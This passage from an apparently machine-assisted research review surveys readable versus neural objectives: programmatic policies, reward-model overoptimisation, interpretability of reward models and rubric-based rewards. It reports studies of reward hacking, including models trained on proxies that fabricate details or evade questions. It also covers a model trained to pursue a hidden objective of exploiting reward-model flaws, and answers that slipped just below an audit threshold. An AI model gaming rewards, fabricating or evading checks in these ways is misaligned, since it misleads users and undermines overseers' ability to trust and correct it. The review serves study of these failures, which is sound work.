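Their own method, DiPRL, penalises the mixture for spreading its probability, so that little remains to discard by the end. These are average scores over three runs, and higher is better:

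| Task | Neural network | VIPER tree | DiPRL program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Grid world with a locked door | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 283 | 164 | 260 |
| Ant-like robot in a maze | −657 | −997 | 220 |

The programs come close to the networks on the easier tasks. The maze is known to be hard for this type of network training, which makes the win there less impressive. DiPRL's program falls short of the mixture's 363, so committing to one program still reduced performance. The language contains only if-then-else rules, and Hu and colleagues expect it to miss the best strategy when that strategy requires loops. They leave tests with human readers to future work, and warn that people may trust a policy too much because its syntax is readable.

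In factory scheduling, restricting policies to programs seems to hurt performance much less. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, learn short programs that choose among five standard rules, such as doing the shortest job first. The programs beat a network choosing among the same rules on all 16 groups of test problems. On the largest problems, their schedules were 1 per cent longer than the best known, against 7 per cent for the network. Networks that build whole schedules themselves outperformed the programs on most of the smaller problems. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the loss from using a program shrinks exponentially as the program gets deeper, but it caps the depth at four because people struggle to read large programs.

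### Programs from language models

Language models now make it possible to skip the work of designing a language and a sketch. In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) have a model write policies in ordinary Python, look at images of the resulting behaviour and revise the code. On two standard control tasks, these policies performed comparably to a neural policy. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) reports that earlier systems left the model to guess the numbers in the code, which often gave poor performance, and adds a numerical search to choose them.

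In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete policies as programs for 16 one-player text games. The programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 reasoning about each move at high effort. GPT-5.2 did better in five games and the programs in three, with eight ties. The programs cost almost nothing to run. Lou and colleagues did not attempt this for two-player games, which they consider much harder because a player has to reason about the opponent.

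They also tried a more modest use of code, in which a language model chooses each move and a program it has written rejects illegal ones. This eliminated illegal moves in test runs of all 145 games they tried. An auditor could read such a program to see which moves it rules out, but a neural network would still choose among the rest.

In *Iterative Policy Structure Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the structure of the policy and names its intermediate quantities, while the numbers come from a demonstration. The model then writes tests of how the policy ought to behave. In a car-racing task, one test showed that the car steered back towards the centre in only 15 per cent of the steps it spent off the track, so the model added a rule for recovery. After several such revisions, the policy's average score rose from 767 to 882,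 about the same as the human demonstrator's 871. An unstructured network trained on the same demonstration scored 637.

The model's assumptions can conflict with what the person does. For instance, the model may include a term that steers against a spin, while the expert steers into the turn. Fitting the numbers to the demonstration can then reverse the term's effect, so its name no longer describes what it does and would mislead an auditor who trusts it.

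### Proofs and the requirements behind them

Being able to prove that a policy meets a requirement is no longer a clear reason to prefer programs to neural networks, at least for small policies. In Gross (2026), *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, a language model writes the weights of a small neural network directly. Software then calculates the exact probability that the policy meets a stated requirement, given a model of the environment. This works even if nobody can read the network. In all six runs, the method produced a policy that met a complex safety requirement. In 2018, by contrast, checking the robustness of a Pong network at a single point took between 12 seconds and more than an hour, compared with about 3 seconds for VIPER's tree.

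Someone still has to read the requirements. In *MAGS* (Wu, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), people audit and freeze the safety requirements before language models write programs and repair them until a checker accepts them. This succeeded in all 220 examples, but separate tests still found failures where a formal requirement did not fully capture the intended behaviour. *SEVerA* (2026) likewise requires generated agent programs to satisfy formal conditions on every valid input, because programs that do well on training examples repeatedly misbehave on new ones.

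A proof about a policy shows that it meets a formal requirement, so someone still has to check that the requirement matches the owner's aims, and people have difficulty reading formal statements. The requirement can be much less complete than a reward, though, because it has to rule out what the owner most wants to avoid but need not specify how to weigh everything else.

### Whether programs generalise better

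In early work, programmatic policies seemed to handle new environments better than neural networks did, which was another reason to use them. In the 2018 racing experiments, the programs completed laps on all four unseen tracks, while the networks crashed on all four. This would matter to an auditor, because a rule checked on one track would be more likely to work on another.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs survived because they drove more slowly. They retrained the networks with a more cautious reward. For a car pointing straight along the track, the reward at each step is

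$$V(\beta - |d|)$$

where $V$ is its speed and $d$ its distance from the centre line. The original experiments used $\beta = 1$, so a car with $d = 0.6$ still gained by going faster. With $\beta = 0.5$, it loses by going faster.

The cautious networks were slower on the tracks they trained on, but most could now finish new ones. Of the 13 that learned the easier training track, 76 per cent finished one new track and 69 per cent the other. All four that learned the harder track finished both of its test tracks, with average lap times slightly or clearly better than the programs'. However, only 17 of 45 training attempts succeeded, and the percentages exclude the failures.

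Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that if the search had found faster programs, those would also have failed on new tracks. If so, part of the programs' apparent robustness came from the search not fully optimising the reward, and a better search could remove it.

Rajabpour and colleagues found a different cause in Karel, a set of grid-world tasks where agents train on small grids and are then tested on grids of 100 by 100 squares. The programs could sense only the squares around them, while one of the networks in the original comparison received the whole grid as input. Another network had the narrow view, but its more complicated design, which included memory, proved hard to train. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the narrow view and its own last action as inputs. It solved four of the five tasks perfectly on the large grids, including two where the programs had averaged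 0.21 and 0.45 out of 1. Every method failed on the fifth. The programs had benefited from a restricted vocabulary that limited what they could sense, and a network can be given the same limits.

The third comparison, in which a car has to leave a tight parking space, is inconclusive. Two of 30 programs solved every test case and none of 15 networks did, but the networks solved 18 per cent of cases on average and the programs 16 per cent.

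Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have an advantage where a task needs a data structure that networks struggle to learn, such as a queue of places to explore. They built a maze with so few walls that following the wall no longer works. A language model wrote a program for it that uses breadth-first search, which explores all the nearest squares before moving further out. The program solved mazes of 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 squares every time, while a network with memory averaged about 0.1 out of 1 on both. The comparison is not quite fair, because breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant squares. Rajabpour and colleagues also expect programs to be easier to understand and verify, to need less experience when the programming language already contains useful functions, and to combine more easily into larger programs.

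## Neural reward models and what can be inspected in them

The readable objectives so far are all built from features that a person or a language model had to name. A neural reward model takes raw input, such as camera images or the text of an answer, and learns whatever internal features help to predict people's choices. If the household robot's owner keeps rejecting routes through the nursery, a network that sees the camera images may learn to give low rewards in rooms with a cot, even though no designer thought of nurseries.

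This is the main argument for a wide hypothesis class, and it is strongest for language, because nobody can list everything that makes an answer good. But it shows only that a network could represent what people want, and training may still fail to produce such a network. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) trained ten language models to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all ten stayed below 0.74. The best reached 0.84 when the researchers also supplied four named features: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it related to the prompt. The text already contained the information about length and refusals, yet naming these features still helped. The researchers adjusted only a small part of each network, so fuller training might have closed some of the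 gap.

### Optimising a learned reward

Once developers have trained a reward model on comparisons between answers, they can optimise its scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers change the language model itself to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

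where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $D$ is the KL divergence of the new model $\pi$ from the model $\pi_0$ that training started with. Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from $\pi_0$.

Developers add the penalty because a reward model may be wrong about answers unlike those it learned from. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that when one number represents many qualities, different answers can get the same score, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one. Optimisation then pushes the model being trained towards whichever is easier to produce.

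Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage. Human judgments would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on these labels, optimised the proxies' scores and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling the gold score followed

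$$R = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The score peaks at $d = a/2b$. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.2, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and picking from more makes the result worse. Gao and his co-authors chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the second $d$.

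Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. The drift penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model.

Random noise alone would not explain the decline. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, each extra point of proxy score would still add half a point of gold score on average. Optimisation would be inefficient, but it would not lower the expected gold score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the proxies' errors must include something other than this kind of noise.

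Later work has found similar curves elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to DPO and similar methods, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for rewards based on written criteria. But an imperfect proxy need not produce this shape. A proxy that scores every answer 10 points too high still ranks them all correctly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. The same paper describes 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues showing that the true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

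### Where overoptimisation stands in 2026

More preference data helps less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a simple model in which the gold scores of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that no method can use $M$ comparisons to raise the average gold score by more than

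$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the largest KL divergence allowed and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If every answer is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the second limit by only about 40 per cent. Developers should therefore let the model drift further only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain closely followed the square root of the logarithm, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

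In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that gold score levelled off, whereas Gao and his co-authors had found that it declined. Wang's team used reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, and 41 to 66 per cent of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. They attribute the plateau to the penalty, and gold score declined slightly when they loosened it.

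They also compared two proxies, one built on the language model Qwen and one on Llama. Both learned from the same pool of comparisons, but the researchers gave the Qwen proxy fewer of them so that both judged about 80 per cent of new comparisons correctly. They then trained language models on each proxy's scores and asked these models simple factual questions and questions about nonexistent laws, novels and companies.

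| Language models | Invented details about things that do not exist | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 83–95% | 10–21% |
| Trained on the Qwen proxy | 97–100% | 10% |
| Trained on the Llama proxy | 17–30% | 67–98% |

Neither proxy reliably separated true answers from false ones. The Qwen proxy favored confident details, and the Llama proxy favored answers that look diligent, such as an explanation of how to look something up. Their accuracy on comparisons did not reveal that the Qwen proxy would lead to fabrication and the Llama proxy to evasion. The same difficulty arises with the Rashomon set of equally good models, and here neither candidate is readable.

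### Containing the true objective without finding it

A larger class of objectives is less likely to exclude the true one, but the learner may still return a different one. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this with simulated robots. A program compared trajectories using a known true reward, and the network received all the information this reward depended on. After 52,326 comparisons, the learned rewards predicted new comparisons well, but robots trained on those rewards performed badly.

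| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The robots scored higher on the learned rewards than robots trained on the true reward did, so poor optimisation alone does not explain their failure. In the feeding task, the spoon had nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the reward kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the person's head. Mistaking something that accompanies success for what determines success is called causal confusion.

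Extra inputs made the problem worse. In the reaching task, the network also received the arm's joint angles and speeds, which have no effect on the true reward. Fast movement happened to be slightly more common in good trajectories, so the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. When the researchers removed the irrelevant inputs, the robot did much better.

More capacity did not reliably help either. Tien and his co-authors measured how far two networks' rewards were from the true reward, on a scale where 0 means equivalent. The larger network was closer on the training data (0.21 compared with 0.23) but further away on the states that robots reached by optimising these rewards (0.71 compared with 0.60). In the regret formula, this loss belongs to the term for a best-fitting reward that produces worse behaviour, and a larger class of reward functions can increase that term.

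The scratching task is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that networks find their own features. To scratch, the robot has to touch the right spot, move the tool while touching it, and not press too hard. The network's inputs contained the measurements needed to infer this, but neither more data nor more capacity was enough. Adding a single input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched greatly improved performance. Leaving out an important input also reduced performance. When the feeding network received no information about the food, the robot brought an empty spoon to the mouth and succeeded 4 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent when the network had that information.

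The researchers diagnosed these failures by calculating how much the reward changes when each input changes slightly. For the feeding robot, this showed that the model still rewarded forward movement after the spoon had passed the mouth. The method worked well here because each input was a named quantity, such as the speed of a joint, but a reward model for text needs other methods.

### Scoring every possible word

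One way to inspect a reward model is to have it score every possible one-token answer to a question, where a token is a word or fragment of text. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten leading open reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, using the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model's vocabulary held about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

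Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. One ranked "LOVE" first and violent words and slurs last, while the other ranked "freedom" first and fragments of computer code near the bottom. Both gave very low scores to words for some minority groups, including "homosexuals" in one case. Christian et al. suggest that these words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data because people rejected hateful text that contained them.

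They also found that most of the models gave higher scores to more common words. This effect may come from the language models the reward models were built from. After they accounted for how positive each word was, the effect remained in eight of the ten models when the question asked for the worst thing ever, but in only two when it asked for the best.

This method can find mistakes that nobody suspected. A designer who forgot the nursery might also forget to check how a reward model scores a word like "homosexuals", but an exhaustive list includes it. However, the list is exhaustive only for one-token answers to a single prompt. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers, and real answers run to hundreds of tokens.

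### Editing answers to test an explanation

For longer answers, researchers can change one thing and see whether the score changes. Wang and colleagues wrote eight rules that each remove one kind of behaviour from an answer, such as formatting or a list of resources, and leave the rest unchanged. For a Qwen language model trained on the Qwen proxy, formatting accounted for 35 per cent of the proxy gain that the gold score did not match, compared with at most 4 per cent with the Llama proxy. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes length and formatting as known weaknesses of reward models. But the eight rules and length together explained at most about half of the unmatched gain.

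Writing such rules requires someone to guess what the reward model responds to. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to make the guesses:

1. The explainer sees two answers to the same prompt, one of which the reward model scored higher. It suggests reasons, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context".
2. Another language model adds this behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
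3. The reward model scores both edited answers. The explanation passes if the addition raised the score and the removal lowered it.
4. The researchers train the explainer to produce more explanations like the ones that passed.

This test measures faithfulness, or whether an explanation describes what affects the score. For three reward models, 38 to 48 per cent of the trained explainer's suggestions passed in both directions, compared with 35 to 38 per cent for GPT-4o without this training.

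In a separate test, a language model was shown one explanation and correctly identified which of the two answers the reward model had scored higher 82 to 92 per cent of the time. An explanation can therefore describe a real difference between two answers and predict which one scored higher, even if that difference did not affect the score. An auditor who judged explanations by how well they fit the answers would accept many that fail the editing test.

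Passing the test is not conclusive either. Even a tiny change in the right direction counts, so if irrelevant edits moved the score up or down at random, a meaningless explanation would pass both ways about a quarter of the time. The edits can also change more than one thing. In one example from He and colleagues, the question is why cattle can fly, and the explanation is that the better answer responds directly before adding context. The edited version puts the context before the statement that cattle cannot fly, but it also rewords the context. The score fell from 7.1 to 5.8, and either change could be responsible.

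The explanations were still good enough to guide further training. He and his co-authors looked for cases in which a reward model disagreed with people and an explanation passed both tests. From 50 pairs of answers, they identified six suspicious patterns in one model's scoring, such as higher scores for padding, grander wording and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. They then added these features to answers that people had rejected and trained the model to keep scoring those answers lower. Its accuracy on a test of reward hacking rose from 70 to 79 per cent, compared with 76 per cent after training on the same amount of ordinary data. For the best of the three models, the targeted data made almost no difference.

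### Features inside the network

Other methods examine the network's internal activity. While it processes an answer, a network holds a long list of numbers $h$, and a single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the pattern for feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how active that feature is. Training keeps the sum close to $h$ while leaving most of the $f_i$ at or near zero. Researchers then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

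In *SAFER*, Shi and colleagues (2025) used this method to find features that are more active on safe answers than on the unsafe ones people rejected. They could make a reward model more or less safe by changing a small share of the training data, chosen using these features. This is better evidence than a plausible name for a feature, because it shows that the features help locate data that affect the scores. But a name based on a feature's strongest examples may not describe its weaker ones. The features also never reproduce $h$ exactly, and what they leave out may affect the score too.

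### Searching for a hidden objective

These methods show what a reward model responds to, but an auditor may also want to know what a language model has learned to pursue. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, ran a blind test. They trained a language model on documents about invented flaws in reward models, such as a tendency to give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit most of these flaws. The model also exploited flaws that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly.

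Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

The result is encouraging, but it does not show that the successful teams found the flaws because they looked inside the network, since they also had the data. The data contained documents that described the flaws outright, which a real auditor would be lucky to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri et al., 2026) extended the approach to 56 models with hidden behaviours and used an AI agent as the investigator. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts and read the replies.

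### Whether inspection makes restriction unnecessary

One argument against restricting rewards to readable forms is that people are poor at reading formulas and code, and do better when they judge particular cases or watch behaviour. Neural reward models allow both. Exhaustive scoring can reveal a bias that no designer would have thought to look for, and targeted training data can weaken a bad habit without narrowing the class of reward functions. Restriction can also reduce performance, as in three aircraft tasks where agents trained on reward trees all flew worse than agents trained on reward networks.

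Checks can also continue during training. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score with the gold score on a random sample of answers and subtracted a penalty if the proxy score had been far too high. Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones. When they raised the share of answers checked from 2 to 20 per cent and kept the expected penalty the same, the win rate of the resulting answers rose by about 4 percentage points.

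The opposing answer is that inspection finds some of what a network rewards but doesn't show how much it missed. An auditor can check all 17 leaves of the aircraft tree and see that one of them is supported by only a single step of one flight. No method described here produces a comparable list of everything a network rewards. An optimiser also searches far more widely than an auditor. Each training run in the experiments with the Qwen and Llama proxies scored about 300,000 answers, whereas He et al. tested their explanations on 300 pairs. If the checks follow a fixed rule, training may also produce answers that avoid them. When Wang et al. checked only answers whose scores crossed a threshold, they found a small excess of answers just below it.

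The second answer is stronger where a small vocabulary covers nearly everything that matters, as it may for an aircraft or a household robot in a familiar house. In those cases, a complete list of what an objective rewards is worth some loss of performance. For judging written answers, nobody has a tree or formula that comes close to covering what people want, so the realistic choice is between inspecting a network and using it without inspection.

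*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang et al., 2026) combines the two approaches by computing the reward as a weighted sum of sparse features. The formula is as simple as the cup robot's, but its features come from the network. An auditor can read the weight on a feature labelled "honest", but must still check whether the feature also responds to answers that only sound honest.

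## Written criteria scored by a language model

A rubric scores answers on written criteria instead of a network's internal features. A person or a language model writes the criteria for each prompt, such as "tells the parent to seek urgent care", and a separate language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets.

Rubrics are therefore only partly human-readable. A rubric is a weighted sum of criteria, and a criterion can be anything that someone can put in a sentence. But what a criterion means in practice depends on the judge, a neural network.

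### Adding up the criteria

Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge decides that the criterion is true of the answer and 0 if not. Criteria that describe faults, such as "recommends aspirin for a child", have negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

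An answer earns a criterion's weight if it has the good quality or avoids the fault that the criterion describes. Its score is the fraction of the total weight that it earns.

Suppose a parent writes that her two-month-old has a fever. The rubric gives 5 points for telling her to get medical care at once, and 1 point for each of eight easier items, such as mentioning fluids. A short answer with the urgent advice and two of the easier items scores 7 out of 13, or 54 per cent. A long answer that omits the urgent advice but includes all eight easier items scores 62 per cent. With equal weights, even trivial criteria can outweigh an essential one. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), an answer that gets the capital of France wrong scores higher than a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

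A designer can check for this before training. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes calculating the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one criterion that experts consider essential. That share is 62 per cent in the fever example. Under the formula in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the share is zero because an answer that fails any essential criterion gets no reward, but someone still has to include that criterion and mark it as essential.

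The weights can also mislead a reader when the judge gives graded scores. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), equally weighted criteria can contribute unequally to the reward even if the judge always distinguishes met criteria from unmet ones. A judge might score one criterion 0.9 when an answer meets it and 0.1 when it does not, and score another 0.6 when met and 0.4 when not. Meeting the first then adds four times as much reward as meeting the second. Converting every score to yes or no removes the difference but produces many ties.

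### When the judge is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. For each subject, they used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in one run and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) in another. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the judges' decisions but did not influence training. On answers the model gave before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of criteria in medicine and 76 per cent in science, while the strong judge agreed on 92 per cent in both.

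Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of new credit was, in the panel's view, for things the answers did not do. The rise was about as large in models two and four times the size. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4 to 29.3 per cent and then fell to 27.7. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6.

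The researchers used language models to sort about 53,000 of these errors. In 36 per cent, the criterion asked for several things and the judge gave credit for an answer that met only some of them. In 35 per cent, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or did not support. In the other 29 per cent, it accepted a related claim, or one on the same topic, in place of the one required. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. An auditor who reads that an answer must explain three examples would reasonably assume that it has to explain all three to earn the points, but the judge may accept a list with no explanations.

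The judge's scores did not reveal the problem, because they kept rising almost to the end. But Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that does not require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

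In the same test, showing the untrained model the medical criteria raised its panel score from 25 to 75 per cent. Training with the weak judge never raised the score above 38 per cent when the model could not see the criteria.

These experiments have to treat the panel's opinion as the truth about the judge's mistakes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting known biases in a judge, so they can identify when a model starts to exploit them.

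### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge does not make up for omissions in the rubric. To test for these, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the original model with answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it scored the answers with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it judged them without the rubric.

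The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long and contained more false claims, probably because the rubrics gave far more weight to what an answer included than to what it avoided. In a sample of about 13,000 criteria, 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style, and only 8.6 per cent rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of disclaimer criteria that answers met rose from 26 to 60 per cent, while the share for criteria about avoiding things fell from 52 to 50 per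 cent.

It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than everything it should avoid. A physician can write down the six facts a parent needs. But an answer can be false, padded, irrelevant or overconfident in too many ways to list, so she would have to guess which of them training will encourage. The household robot in the nursery raised the same problem, although here the criteria can use any words in English. The ratings also resemble the situation in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, where an objective mentions only some of what people care about, because every added claim makes an answer less concise and might be wrong.

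A broad criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers every false claim, but the judge has to check each claim itself. The readable part of the reward therefore becomes complete only by leaving more of the judgement to the neural part. Such criteria carried 3.6 per cent of the weight. Answers met slightly more of them, up from 36 to 39 per cent, though the panel rated the answers less correct overall.

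Mahmoud and colleagues present the imbalance only as a plausible cause because they did not retrain the model with different weights or more criteria about faults. They ran each training setup only once. The panel consists of language models that may miss the same things the judges miss, although its decisions on individual criteria matched those of medical and science experts about as well as experts match each other.

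The judging "without the rubric" also used written criteria. The panel's instructions listed the qualities in the table and required it to rank a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors. Most patients would probably agree with that ranking, but the instruction favoured the original model. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, so the size of the loss depends a good deal on the questions.

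### How the criteria combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the same reversal to the weighted sum. The study trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, written by physicians, that assess whether the answer makes the right decision for the particular user.

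| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the weighted sum replied with nearly 11,000 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that it should not bury the referral in text.

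The researchers could see the incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, a smaller change than paraphrasing caused. An auditor could run the same test on any rubric.

Grouping changes the incentive because a group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose the model gives the urgent advice in 10 per cent of answers and mentions fluids in 50 per cent, independently, and the two criteria have equal weight. Under a weighted sum, raising either rate by 50 percentage points adds 0.25 to the expected reward. If the criteria are grouped, the expected reward is initially 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Mentioning fluids in every answer raises it only to 0.10, while giving the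 urgent advice in 60 per cent of answers raises it to 0.30.

The proposed method, ProRubric, also adds a failure clause to each group. For example, a group might not count if the answer delays urgent care. The clause is in effect a new criterion about what to avoid, so the two explanations for the reversal are compatible. Versions of ProRubric that gave partial credit, or put everything in one group, recovered about as much appropriateness. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against rewarding each criterion separately than for any particular alternative.

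None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. The group scores are still added together, and ProRubric's answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's. Training the model to imitate example answers, with no reward, gave a much higher appropriateness score, 66.3, but lowered the model's score on a set of hard science questions by 5 points. The results also varied by subject. A weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points in writing, and regrouping the original criteria recovered little in science. Judges without a rubric can also disagree widely. In science, one preferred the untrained model in 1 per cent of comparisons and another in 90 per cent.

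Grouping makes the reward somewhat harder to audit, because the judge gives one verdict per group and a reader can't see which criterion failed. It may also be unnecessary when no model is being optimised against the reward. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's decisions fixed and found that neither reweighting the criteria nor arranging them in a hierarchy consistently improved the scoring of existing answers. A weighted sum may rank ordinary answers well enough and become harmful only when a model learns to exploit it.

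### Repairing a rubric

The simplest repair leaves the criteria as they are. At each training step, *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria for a prompt and scores all the answers on the rest. A trick that satisfies one criterion then no longer raises the score every time. If several criteria are nearly the same, the method can drop them together, because dropping three copies separately at a rate of 50 per cent would remove all three only one time in eight.

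Late in training, dropout raised the largest model's score from a stronger judge from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent in science. Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Dropout also cannot help when the written criteria omit a requirement.

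*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding requirements missing from a rubric before training starts. One language model tries to write an answer that gets full marks but has a serious defect. For a question about the capital of France, it might write that Paris is the capital and is in Asia. If an independent judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and the cycle repeats up to seven times. On pairs of answers where the better one was known, the revised rubrics picked it 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 per cent for the best competing method and 70.1 per cent for rubrics written in one attempt. Models trained on the revised rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

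This repair is promising because it searches for omissions as an optimiser would, but it can fix only defects that the attacking model produces and the judge recognises, and training may turn up others. As a next step, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest updating rubrics during training with a 2025 method by Rezaei and others. The method compares pairs of answers and derives new criteria from their differences, so it can catch habits that did not exist when training began. Someone who approved the original rubric would then have to keep reading the new criteria.

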